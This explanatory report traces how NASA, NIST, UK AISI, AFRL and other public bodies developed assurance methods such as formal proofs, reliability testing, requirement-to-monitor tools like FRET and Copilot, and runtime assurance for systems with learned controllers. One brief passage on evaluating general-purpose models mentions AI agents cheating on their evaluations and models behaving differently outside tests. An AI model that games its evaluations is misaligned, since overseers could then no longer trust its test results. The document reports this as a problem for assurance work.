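# The role of government research laboratories in AI assurance methods

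## What is AI assurance, and which public bodies work on it?

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence, and an argument from that evidence, that an AI system meets stated requirements to a stated degree of confidence. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word "assurance" to accountancy and divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating its risks, and communicating the results to the people who must decide whether to rely on it. A glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *security assurance* more briefly as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. Those grounds must be reasons that somebody other than the developer could check.

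Companies and universities do much of this work. Public bodies are also involved because many of the older methods come from aviation and defence, where governments ran laboratories and provided the funding, and because several governments have set up institutes since 2023 to test the most capable AI models.

### A drone that must stay well clear

US flight rules require pilots to watch for other traffic and alter course to pass "well clear" of it, and for most of aviation's history pilots judged for themselves what that meant. A drone has no pilot on board, so operators who want to fly one beyond their line of sight must apply to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a waiver or exemption and explain how the drone will avoid other aircraft. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 such waivers by December 2025, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), an audit for the US Congress.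 Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that a general rule was still under federal review on 3 December.

Before a computer can stay well clear, someone has to turn the phrase into a specification: a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, against which engineers check it. A science and research panel, with NASA among its members, did this for larger drones. On the panel's definition, two aircraft have lost well clear when

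(r < 4,000 ft, or both d < 4,000 ft and τ < 35 s), and h < 450 ft.

Here r is the current horizontal distance between the aircraft, d is the horizontal distance at their closest approach if both hold their course, and h is their difference in height. The remaining term, τ = (r² − 4,000²) / (r × v), estimates the seconds left before the gap closes, where v is the speed at which r is shrinking. Because of τ, two aircraft at the same height that approach head-on at a combined 300 knots lose well clear at about 18,600 feet, or three nautical miles, long before they come within 4,000 feet of each other.

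Engineers can now check the drone in two ways. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as showing that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as showing that it does its intended job in its intended environment. To verify the drone, engineers check that it respects the formula. To validate it, they check that respecting the formula prevents collisions and still leaves the drone usable.

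A system can pass one check and fail the other. Lincoln Laboratory's *Low-SWAP Detect and Avoid* (2019) called the panel's definition very safe but perhaps needlessly large around aircraft without the collision-avoidance equipment that airliners carry. Small drones could not carry the big radar needed for such distances, and the panel later arrived at a simpler working figure for them of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. AOPA's *Safe separation defined* reported that this figure was still subject to validation.

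Sometimes the specification is wrong. Most of the FAA's waivers rely on ADS-B, a radio system that aircraft use to broadcast their GPS positions. The message has room for only 35 bits of position data, so the sender transmits a compressed position that matches about 1,800 places on the globe, and the receiver works out which one is right. Pilots and manufacturers had reported inaccurate positions. Dutle (2024), in *Formal Methods in the Field Air*, recounts how a team at NASA's Langley Research Center built a mathematical model of the scheme and found errors in the published requirements. A receiver that met those requirements could place an aircraft hundreds of miles from its true position, so verifying it against them would not have caught the fault.

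### Five kinds of evidence

Formal verification gives the strongest but narrowest evidence. It means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precisely written property for all inputs the property covers. The Langley team did this for DAIDALUS, its software for predicting a loss of well clear and finding manoeuvres that avoid one. Using PVS, a program that checks proofs mechanically, they proved that the software predicts exactly when the aircraft would be too close on their projected paths. They also proved properties of the definition of well clear that no number of test flights could establish. One is symmetry, which means both aircraft in an encounter compute the same status, so neither carries more of the burden. Another is that an alert cannot vanish and then reappear while both aircraft fly straight.

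But these theorems are about a model, and NASA's documentation states its main assumption, that the other aircraft does not manoeuvre. Users run Java or C++ versions rather than the PVS model itself, and Langley checks those versions by comparing their numerical output with the model's. So even in this showcase for proof, the link between theorem and aircraft depends partly on testing.

DAIDALUS is also an easy case because people wrote every line of it. Many drones use cameras to spot aircraft that broadcast nothing, and the software that processes the images is often a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Nobody knows how to specify, pixel by pixel, what counts as an aircraft, so researchers cannot prove that the network recognises aircraft correctly and have had to settle for proving narrower properties.

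Engineers test a system by running it, or a simulation of it, and recording what happens, which doesn't require such a formula for its internal workings. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *em overview* describes statistical models of how aircraft encounter each other in flight, which the laboratory built from operational data so that others could simulate many encounters. Flight tests add real radios, sensors and weather. *DAIDALUS Observations From UAS Integration in the NAS Project Flight Test 4* describes a campaign in which NASA flew with General Atomics and Honeywell and looked for problems between the new software and existing collision-avoidance equipment.

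A test record with no failures can only put an upper limit on a system's failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 100,000 clean encounters support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3 in 100,000. The FAA expected more than a million commercial drones in the United States by the end of 2025, and if each had one such encounter a year, this limit would still allow around 30 failures annually. The limit holds only if the simulated encounters resemble the real ones.

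In runtime assurance, a monitor watches the system while it operates and switches to a trusted backup when a safety condition is about to fail. On a drone with a neural network as its planner, the monitor could recompute the well-clear prediction every second and hand control to a simple avoidance routine when a violation was imminent. This approach is attractive because engineers don't have to prove anything about the network. They do have to trust the monitor, the backup and the switch between them, and show that the switch happens early enough.

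They also have to trust the data. DAIDALUS does not filter or combine sensor readings, and its functions return invalid values without warning when they receive invalid inputs, so the surrounding program has to catch the problem. Some gliders, balloons and crop dusters are not required to broadcast their position, and a monitor that relies on ADS-B alone would miss any that don't. Pilots' groups and others in general aviation told GAO that the safest arrangement today is ADS-B plus a second sensor, such as a camera, a microphone or ground radar.

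None of this transfers easily to a general-purpose model. The drone's operator might also use a large language model to turn customers' requests into flight plans. Nobody can list all the possible requests, and "plan sensibly" is too vague to be a specification. People instead use evaluation, designing tests that measure what a model can do or tends to do. For instance, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested hacking skills and found that two leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

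An evaluation can establish that a model has a capability, since the model displays it during the test. Failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a better prompt or better tools might have brought success, and the model may behave differently outside the test. High scores can also mislead. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US government's AI testing unit, has written on its research blog about AI agents that cheat on their evaluations.

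An assurance case, or safety case, combines the other evidence. NIST's *assurance case* defines it as a reasoned, auditable artifact that supports a top-level claim with argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. For the drone, the claim might be that it will stay well clear of other aircraft along a given delivery route. The evidence would include simulations for the choice of distances, proofs for the prediction algorithm, comparison tests for the code, and flight trials for the sensors. The case would also list the assumption that other aircraft fly straight, so that reviewers could challenge it.

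An assurance case adds no evidence of its own, and a well-formed case can still be wrong. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering. Systems and software assurance. Assurance case*, sets requirements for a case's structure but explicitly none for the quality of its contents. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, holds that a compelling argument must be indefeasible, which means roughly that nobody can think of new information that would overturn it. This requirement is demanding even for a drone, and it is hard to see how anyone could currently meet it for a general-purpose model.

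### The public bodies

The bodies that work on these methods differ more in how they work than in what they study. An in-house laboratory employs its own researchers. The main example here is NASA, an independent US government agency for aeronautics and space. Its Langley center in Virginia has a branch devoted to safety-critical avionics.

A funding agency pays others to do research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the Department of Defense, has no laboratories of its own, so its program managers choose outside teams. Its aim in AI, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), is to advance the state of the art and turn it into new capabilities for national security. The FAA, part of the Department of Transportation, is responsible for keeping the airspace safe and efficient, and it funds research that may inform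 its own rules.

Measurement institutes work out how to measure things reliably and help write standards. *Establishment, functions, and activities*, a statute on GovInfo, makes NIST a science, engineering, technology and measurement laboratory within the US Department of Commerce. NIST's AI work covers research, testing, guidelines and standards, according to its web page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026). The page's title is the current US administration's term for AI of any kind. Britain's counterpart is the National Physical Laboratory, a government-owned company that maintains the country's measurement standards and helps lead its AI Standards Hub.

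AI safety institutes are much newer and concentrate on the most capable models. UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. CAISSI (the US center) is part of NIST and serves as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI under voluntary agreements. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in autumn 2026. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the 2025 change as a continuation of the same core mission.

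The United States also has a hybrid, the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). A university, nonprofit or company runs it, and a government agency is its long-term sponsor. Under the procurement rule *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an FFRDC must meet a special long-term need that neither in-house staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well, and it gets unusual access to government and supplier data, including sensitive data. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the Department of Defense, develops technology for national security. It also advises on civil aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *MIT Lincoln Labs responds to FAA UAS BVLOS request for comment* describes its advice to the Federal Aviation Administration on when the small-drone distances should apply.

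The categories leak. NASA hires contractors, UK AISI gives grants, and the US center is a safety institute inside a measurement institute.

### How public money becomes a method

The simplest route is for a laboratory's own staff to do the research. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium, RTCA, a private body that writes avionics standards, turned to NASA to test its detect-and-avoid standard and build a working model of the software. Employees at NASA's Langley Research Center wrote the model, called DAIDALUS, and NASA says RTCA included it in an appendix to the standard.

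Company staff join the work under contract, often alongside public employees. In *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, Chen, Gill and colleagues analysed four candidate definitions of well clear. The nine authors came from Lincoln Laboratory, NASA's Ames Research Center and two firms, so the paper can't be clearly classed as either government or industry work.

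Grants tie the funding agency less closely to the results. The FAA pays universities for drone research through a Center of Excellence. One early product was *Small UAS Detect and Avoid Requirements Necessary for Limited Beyond Visual Line* (Askelson and Cathey, 2017), from the University of North Dakota and New Mexico State University. Its opening pages carry a notice that the FAA "neither endorses nor rejects the findings". The center later ran a project to validate the small-drone distances, in which several universities worked with the Belgian company Unifly (Unifly, 2026). *FAA Awards $12 Million for BVLOS Drone Research* (Ryan, 2026) reported new awards in October for detect-and-avoid systems and other drone technology.

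In a competition, the agency sets a task and pays the teams that do it best, as DARPA did with its AI Cyber Challenge for software that finds and repairs security flaws. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the public laboratory contributes staff, equipment or data, and the outside partner contributes its own share. The laboratory does not have to pay the partner. NIST lists a CRADA between the US center and OpenMined, a nonprofit.

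With so many routes, "a government laboratory developed it" can mean many things. It is clearer to ask separately whether the public body invented the method, paid for it, measured how well it works, or maintained it afterwards, since a yes to one is no evidence for the others. NASA can claim all four for DAIDALUS, though it shared the flight tests with two companies and the work on the underlying definition of "well clear" with a panel. It issued numbered releases of the software in 2017, 2019 and 2020. For the university research on small drones, the FAA's clearest contribution was funding.

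## Why did NASA start proving software correct?

NASA turned to proof because it wanted computers to fly airliners, and nobody could test a computer for long enough to show that this was safe. Designers hoped to save fuel by giving up some of an aircraft's natural stability, so a computer would have to keep correcting its flight. If that computer failed, the crew might not be able to take over. NASA's *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985) gives the agency's target as a probability of failure of no more than 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) over a ten-hour flight. Later work at Langley often used one in a billion per hour, which is ten times looser but still extremely hard to demonstrate.

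### Why testing falls short

If a computer fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Setting this chance to 5%, as with the drone's simulated encounters, gives an upper limit on λ of about 3/T, at 95% confidence.

Getting 3/T down to one in a billion takes 3 billion hours of testing, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand machines could do it in 34 years if none of them failed. After a failure, the engineers would presumably fix the bug, leaving them with a new program that has no test record.

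Langley researchers Butler and Finelli examined and rejected the ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software doesn't wear out, so its bugs are present from the start, and the only randomness is in the inputs it receives from the aircraft. Butler and Finelli assume every input has the same small probability p of triggering a failure. With K inputs an hour, the probability of failing within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt). A flight-control program takes in about ten inputs a second, so the ten-hour target requires a p of roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Holding p constant makes the testers' job easier, since they would otherwise have to estimate it separately for each stage of the flight.

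One way around the problem is to extrapolate. Engineers record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, fit a curve, and predict when the program will be good enough. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability dropped from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of such figures and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take an average of 340,000 years.

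Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours, and engineers could feasibly test each version. If the failures are not independent, the probability of system failure could be as high as 1% per hour.

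Separately written versions of a program do not seem to fail independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Engineers can't solve this by measuring how often versions fail together, because that rate also has to be below the target, and measuring it takes as long as testing the whole system.

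The argument has limits. Under Butler and Finelli's formula, engineers would need only about 1.3 years to test a program that receives one input a day if they could run ten tests a second. Butler and Finelli set such cases aside because flight control is nothing like that. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. But he doubts that quantifying reliability is practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, agrees with the Langley researchers that anyone can scientifically justify claiming only fairly modest levels of reliability.

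A theorem about a program does not give its failure rate, and Butler and Finelli concede that no experiment could show whether proof or voting between versions works better at this level of reliability. But proof might deal with design errors, leaving engineers with hardware failures, whose rates they can measure. NASA had already paid for an attempt to divide the problem this way.

### SIFT and the faulty clock

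In 1973, NASA asked SRI, a nonprofit research institute, to build an experimental computer that could control an aircraft's safety-critical functions, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*. The result was SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance). Goodloe's *Formal Methods Applied to Safety-Critical Systems* describes two contracts in the late 1970s, one for SRI and the Bendix Corporation to build the computer and one for SRI to prove its operating system correct. Langley received the computer in 1981.

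*SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) explains that the SIFT computer's main processors were ordinary minicomputers. Its reliability was supposed to come from software. Several processors ran each important task, and the system took a majority vote on the results and stopped using processors that had permanently failed. SRI could then split the safety argument into two parts. A probability model would use measured hardware failure rates to calculate the chance that enough processors kept working, and a proof would show that the system computed the right answer whenever enough of them worked.

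Voting turned out to be harder than it looks because the processors have to keep their clocks roughly in step, or they will vote on results from different moments. Suppose three processors exchange clock readings and each adopts the middle one. A's clock reads 100 milliseconds and B's reads 110, but C is broken and sends 90 to A and 120 to B. A has 90, 100 and 110, so it stays at 100. B has 100, 110 and 120, so it stays at 110. Both have followed the rule, but neither has corrected its clock, so the two clocks can keep drifting apart. If A and B compare the readings C sent them, A still cannot tell whether B or C is misreporting.

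A fourth processor, D, solves the problem. Suppose its clock reads 105, and each processor discards its highest and lowest readings and averages the remaining two. Whatever C sends, the three working clocks end up within 5 milliseconds of each other, down from 10. Computer scientists call a fault that looks different to different observers a Byzantine fault, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. A system without unforgeable signatures on its messages needs 3f + 1 processors to tolerate f such faults.

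*Design Verification of SIFT* (Moser, Melliar-Smith and Schwartz, 1987) recounts that SRI's researchers discovered three clocks were not enough while they were writing SIFT's specification. This shows the value of specifications, because engineers could have tested three clocks for a long time without meeting a fault that misled two processors in the way needed to expose the problem.

### Why the proof failed

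SRI organised the proof as a stack of descriptions of the same computer. The top one was supposed to be short enough for someone outside computer science to check. It stated roughly that the system applies the right function to its inputs while enough processors are safe. The next added copies of each task and voting, the one below that added processors running on separate clocks, and the lowest described individual procedures in the programming language Pascal. For each pair of neighbours, the researchers defined the upper description's terms using the lower one's, then tried to prove the upper description's axioms as theorems of the lower one. If every proof succeeded, anything that followed from the top description would also be true of the bottom one.

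In July 1983 Langley invited about 20 researchers, including known advocates and known skeptics of formal verification, to spend two days examining this work in Atlanta. Many had read SRI's publications and expected a nearly complete proof. According to NASA's record of the meeting, they found a partial proof of the design. Programmers had written the delivered machine's code before the lowest-level specification was available. SRI's researchers had then written a cleaned-up Pascal version to reason about, and had made little progress on the assembly-language parts.

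The panel also found problems in the design proof. Three of the axioms, all for basic mathematical notions, were either inconsistent or didn't mean what SRI intended. An inconsistency is serious because anything follows from a contradiction, including the theorem one hopes to prove. The panel also needed a day and a half to understand the top description, which was supposed to be readable. The panel agreed that SRI's claims had been "strongly misleading".

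SRI replied that the purpose had been to advance the science of verification, not to prove this one computer correct. Its researchers had also found four design faults and could not think of any test sequence that would have exposed them. In one case, tasks that were not due to run failed to refresh their default results, so errors from brief hardware faults could build up in those results. Finding these faults seems to be the project's best evidence for the method, and it didn't depend on finishing the proof.

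The proof may also have made the computer worse to use. Between the 1978 design and the delivered machine, fixed time slots had replaced flexible scheduling. Application programmers had to draw up a schedule for every possible combination of working and failed processors. The panel suspected that the demands of verification explained some of these changes. *An assessment of the real-time application capabilities of the SIFT computer system* called the machine a significant achievement with an "unusual and restrictive interface".

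By 1987 SRI had redone the design proofs with better software, but Moser and colleagues still described such work as a tour de force. A cycle of checking and proof often took closer to an hour than a minute. The computer couldn't hold the full specification in memory, so they had to divide it up, and couldn't produce the dependency tree that would have shown no proof was missing.

Butler, who had been NASA's contract monitor for the SIFT project, wrote in *Formal Methods at NASA Langley* (2002) that people considered the SIFT verification a failure because it missed its primary objective, a verified operating system. He also credited it with important results on clock synchronization and on reaching agreement despite Byzantine faults. The judgment of failure applies only to the proof, and SRI says the machine itself ran for years at Langley.

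### From SIFT to PVS

Langley kept pursuing proof but became more careful about what to attempt. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argued that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system for it. Langley applied this idea, with SRI's help, in its next flight computer project, the Reliable Computing Platform.

The proof tools also needed work. Goodloe traces PVS, the prover that Langley later used for DAIDALUS, back through a verification system called Enhanced HDM (EHDM) to decision procedures by SRI's Robert Shostak, which settle certain kinds of formula automatically. SRI built EHDM, the system used for the 1987 SIFT proofs, for another public customer, the US National Computer Security Center.

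*Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Architectures*, by Owre, Rushby and colleagues, attributes much of PVS's design to work on the Reliable Computing Platform. Assumptions and requirements kept changing, so the researchers often had to modify finished proofs. Other people also had to understand those proofs and build on them. SRI wanted a prover that made such revisions manageable.

Suppose an engineer uses a prover to check a voter that takes inputs a, b and c from three processors. The voter outputs a if a = b, and c otherwise. The engineer must prove that the voter outputs the correct value v whenever at least two of the three inputs equal v. With 32-bit inputs, there are about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations of a, b and c. Trying a billion combinations per second would take about 2.5 trillion years.

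The prover works with symbols instead. It lets a, b, c and v stand for arbitrary values, so anything it establishes holds for all of them. Then it splits the assumption into cases:

- If a and b equal v, then a = b, so the voter outputs a, which is v.
- If a and c equal v, the voter outputs one or the other, and both are v.
- If b and c equal v, the voter outputs a only when a = b, which makes it v, and otherwise outputs c, which is also v.

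PVS can do this kind of splitting and substitution automatically, and a person guides it through harder proofs. If the engineer had typed b instead of c at the end of the program, PVS couldn't have proved the second case. It would have had to show that b equals v, given only that a and c equal v and that b differs from a. The engineer could see the bug from that unproved goal.

The theorem does not cover working processors that start from different values, as the clocks did. In that case the voter's inputs may all differ, and a Byzantine fault can still make processors that run this voter reach different answers.

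### Errors in a commercial chip

The AAMP5 was a much larger test. Collins Commercial Avionics, a division of Rockwell International, designed this processor for uses such as cockpit displays. It had about 500,000 transistors, compared with tens of thousands in earlier formally verified designs. Starting in 1993, Collins and SRI used PVS to verify some of its microcode, the small built-in programs that carry out each instruction. NASA and Collins sponsored the work, and *Formal Verification of the AAMP5 Microprocessor* (1995) reports the results.

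The team described the chip twice, once as a programmer sees it and once as a set of registers and the data moving between them. Call the programmer's version of an instruction F, the steps of its microcode f₁ to fₙ, and the translation from the detailed state to the programmer's view A. The microcode is correct if, for every valid starting state s,

F(A(s)) = A(fₙ(…f₁(s)…)).

Translating first and then applying the instruction must give the same result as running the microcode and then translating. In practice the condition was more complicated, because the chip begins one instruction before it has finished the previous one.

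The researchers found two real errors while writing the specification, before they had proved anything. One could let the top of the stack, an area of working memory, wrap around without an overflow warning. This would have caused a failure only with an unusual configuration, a badly sized stack and a particular sequence of instructions. The other error set a register wrongly when a procedure call overflowed the stack, because the reference manual was unclear about what should happen. Collins fixed both before making the first chips. Standard tests would have caught the register error, but probably only after those chips had arrived.

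The proofs then exposed two errors that Collins had deliberately left or placed in the microcode. Engineers had already found one after the first fabrication, and Collins had designed the other to get past reviews, testing and simulation. Proof therefore passed a fair test, though one with only two errors, while the previously unknown bugs were found by writing things down precisely. In his slides for Rockwell Collins, *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, Miller (2012) counts only one real error, without explaining the difference.

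Inspectors at Collins found 47 major defects in the specifications themselves, even though these had been carefully prepared for review. Many were quick to fix, but they show why a proof against an unreviewed specification gives much less assurance than it appears to.

Miller puts the work at 308 hours per instruction, which matches the project's 3,390 recorded hours divided by the 11 instructions the team had verified. Only 240 of the recorded hours went into verifying the core instructions. Most of the rest went into training, specifications, inspections and reusable groundwork, so the average is a poor guide to how long one more proof would take.

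The effort fell to 38 hours per instruction for 57 instructions on the AAMP-FV, a follow-on chip that Collins designed but never made. Miller attributes the reduction to experience and reuse. Some of it must also have come from the chip's simpler design and its having a fifth as many transistors.

### Whose work was it?

NASA supplied the problem and much of the money. Its own staff wrote the case against relying on tests, helped develop the Reliable Computing Platform, and completed a library of PVS theories about bit sequences that the AAMP5 work needed. The agency also organised and published a review that embarrassed its contractor, and that review may have been as useful as any of the proofs.

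Most of the inventions came from SRI, whose researchers designed SIFT, worked out how to reach agreement despite Byzantine faults, and created PVS. On the AAMP5 project, SRI recorded about 2,000 hours, including all 800 for the proof stage. Collins contributed the chip, part of the funding and the other 1,400 hours, many of them spent revising and inspecting specifications. Bill Carter at IBM had already pioneered microcode verification in the 1970s.

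Even "Langley's team" is imprecise, since *NASA Langley Research and Technology-Transfer Program in Formal Methods* describes a group of five civil servants together with contractors from SRI and two other companies.

NASA's most distinctive contribution to the AAMP5 was probably to bring the parties together. In *NASA Langley's Research and Technology-Transfer Program in Formal Methods*, Butler, Carreño and colleagues (2002) describe a strategy of finding an interested company, paying experts to work on one of its real products, and hoping that the company then starts its own program. Collins did, hiring a specialist in 1996 to bring formal methods into its product lines, and Miller lists later projects for the National Security Agency, the Air Force and DARPA. Collins might have started one without NASA, since its interest dates from an industry study it joined in 1991, but the AAMP5 was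 its most ambitious attempt at formal methods up to then.

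## How do NASA's tools check systems that contain learned components?

NASA's tools mostly check the system around the learned component, because engineers don't design a neural network step by step the way they designed SIFT or the AAMP5. NASA's researchers have built tools for specifying what the whole system must do, monitoring it in operation, and searching simulations for failures. In *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, his slides for the project's closing workshop, Brat counts more than ten such tools from NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Of the main ones, only SafeDNN analyses the network itself.

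### From a sentence to an alarm

Suppose engineers write this requirement for how a drone's learned controller should avoid another aircraft: "When distance falls below 250 m, the controller shall within 2 seconds command a turn." The requirement leaves unclear whether the controller must command another turn if the other aircraft stays close, and whether a turn already under way counts.

FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, makes engineers settle such questions by writing in a restricted English called FRETISH. A requirement has up to six parts: a scope (such as "in flight mode"), a condition, a component, the word "shall", a timing and a response. The drone's requirement becomes:

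Upon distance < 250 the controller shall within 2 seconds satisfy turn_commanded

In FRETISH, "upon" refers to the moment when the condition becomes true. The controller doesn't have to command another turn while the aircraft stays within 250 m, and a turn command already in force at that moment satisfies the requirement.

FRET then translates the sentence into temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. A monitor can't see the future, so it needs a formula about the past. Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements*, set out the translation, which for this requirement simplifies to

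H[ Y²(entered ∧ ¬turn) → (turn ∨ Y turn) ]

H means "at every step so far", Y means "one step ago", and Y² means "two steps ago". "Entered" is true at a step when the distance drops below 250 m. So if the distance dropped below 250 m two steps ago and the controller was not commanding a turn then, it must have commanded one a step ago or be commanding one now.

A tool called Ogma converts the formula into Copilot, a language for monitors, and Copilot's compiler produces C code that the drone's software calls at every step. With one step a second, a short flight might go like this:

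| Second | Distance (m) | Turn commanded? | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | no | silent |
| 1 | 258 | no | silent |
| 2 | 246 | no | silent |
| 3 | 234 | no | silent |
| 4 | 222 | no | alarm |
| 5 | 210 | yes | alarm |

The two-second window runs from second 2 to second 4. The controller turns at second 5, but the alarm stays on because the formula covers the whole flight so far. Each alarm calls a routine that the engineers write separately. The routine might log the event, warn the operator or take over.

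A formal requirement can still fail to capture the intended behaviour. A controller that commanded a turn at second 3 and cancelled it at second 4 would pass, and so would one that turned towards the other aircraft.

The formula also counts steps, not seconds, so the time limit is right only if the monitor runs once a second. In *Monitoring ROS2*, Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) extended Ogma to robots that use ROS2, a popular robotics framework. Their monitors ran whenever a new input arrived, so two steps could pass in a fraction of a second. They left a fixed clock for later work.

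The same paper describes a use of R2U2, another monitoring tool that connects to FRET and can run as a hardware circuit. Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station, had developed a fault that made its control system freeze and wait for instructions from Houston. Researchers adapted R2U2 to the robot and showed that the tool's algorithms could identify faults efficiently in real time.

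A faulty monitor can endanger a mission, so researchers have also checked the translation. Conrad and colleagues used PVS, the prover from the AAMP5 project, to show that FRET's method produces a past-time formula with the right meaning for each of the 160 combinations of scope, condition and timing that FRETISH allows. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation Experience Report*, a tool called CopilotVerifier proves for each monitor that the compiled code gives the same outputs as the Copilot version for the same inputs. Neither proof covers Ogma, which comes between FRET and Copilot.

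### Finding faults in the requirements

FRET can also check whether any system could meet a set of requirements. In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, Pressburger, Katis and colleagues tried this on a concept for an electric aircraft that takes off on rotors and cruises on wings. They worked part-time for eight months and met regularly with the researchers designing the controls.

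In one landing scenario, the aircraft started at 120 knots, could change speed by at most 10 knots per step, and had to be flying on its rotors alone within 10 steps. FRET reported that this was impossible. The aircraft could switch to rotors alone only at 20 knots or below, so it needed 10 steps to slow down and one more to switch. The requirements were achievable with a limit of 11 steps.

An earlier draft wrongly allowed the aircraft to switch directly from flying on its wings to flying on its rotors at about 120 knots, because the team had not written that the aircraft must stay in a mode when no condition for leaving it applied. A monitor built from that draft would not have flagged the switch.

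People still have to choose the numbers that go into FRET. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalised 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed, and ended up with 117 distinct ones. "Timely" became 5 steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. Both values came from an expert who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory and who spent about ten hours with the team clarifying vague wording.

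### Switching in time

In *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors*, Perez, Mavridou and colleagues tested a monitor in a flight simulator. Their requirement gave the autopilot 10 seconds to bring the airspeed back up to 100 metres per second. When they made the aircraft stall, the alarm came on after 10 seconds below that speed, exactly as specified, but after the stall had begun.

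The team also attached monitors to code for two of Lockheed Martin's published test problems and ran the code on random inputs. This exposed violations of requirements within seconds in some cases where exhaustive checking had run out of time. So these monitors are useful for testing before a flight, when a late alarm does no harm.

During flight, NASA's tools can only report violations. Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020) make this point in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* about their own plan to add Copilot monitors to ICAROUS, NASA's software for autonomous drones. One monitor would alert the operator if the drone came within both 250 feet horizontally and 50 feet vertically of another aircraft, but by then the drone would already have broken the separation rule.

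Runtime assurance has to act earlier, because its switching rule must transfer control to the trusted backup while the backup can still keep the drone safe.

Suppose the drone must stay at least 30 m from a mast. It is flying straight at the mast at 20 m/s, and the backup can brake at up to 4 m/s². Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, which here is 50 m, so the backup must start braking at least 80 m from the mast. A drone 60 m away still meets the 30 m requirement, but even if the backup brakes fully at once, the drone will stop only 10 m from the mast.

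Even 80 m is too late if the monitor checks only once a second. Because the learned controller is untrusted, the rule must allow for the worst thing the controller could do before the next check, which is to accelerate. At 4 m/s², the drone would cover 22 m in that second and reach 24 m/s, and it would then need 72 m to stop. Adding the 30 m limit gives a switching distance of 124 m.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), an in-house laboratory, has done much to develop this approach. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the rule now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which a given controller will keep obeying it forever. The drone at 60 m is in the first set but not the second. A drone that stops and hovers will eventually run out of battery, so to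 obey the rule forever, its backup may also have to land it.

Their main example is a system that the Air Force put on F-16s in late 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller here was a person, which suits the argument because runtime assurance doesn't depend on how the main controller works.

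Engineers can therefore retrain a network without verifying the backup and the switch again. But the guarantee depends on the model of the aircraft's motion, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it becomes invalid if the real aircraft behaves very differently from the model. They also don't regard runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

Switching too early is also a problem. If the drone's operators want it to inspect the mast from 40 m, a rule that takes over at 124 m makes the learned controller useless at that speed. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper with two AFRL co-authors, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues call existing designs overly conservative and add that some could in principle still be unsafe. Their method let the untrusted controller fly more of the time in simulations with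 aircraft models, while guaranteeing safety.

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) went further and trained the switching rule itself. In a realistic flight simulator, the trained rule consistently outperformed one that people had designed. But better average performance doesn't guarantee safety, and this design puts a learned component in the one part of the system where engineers had been trying to avoid it.

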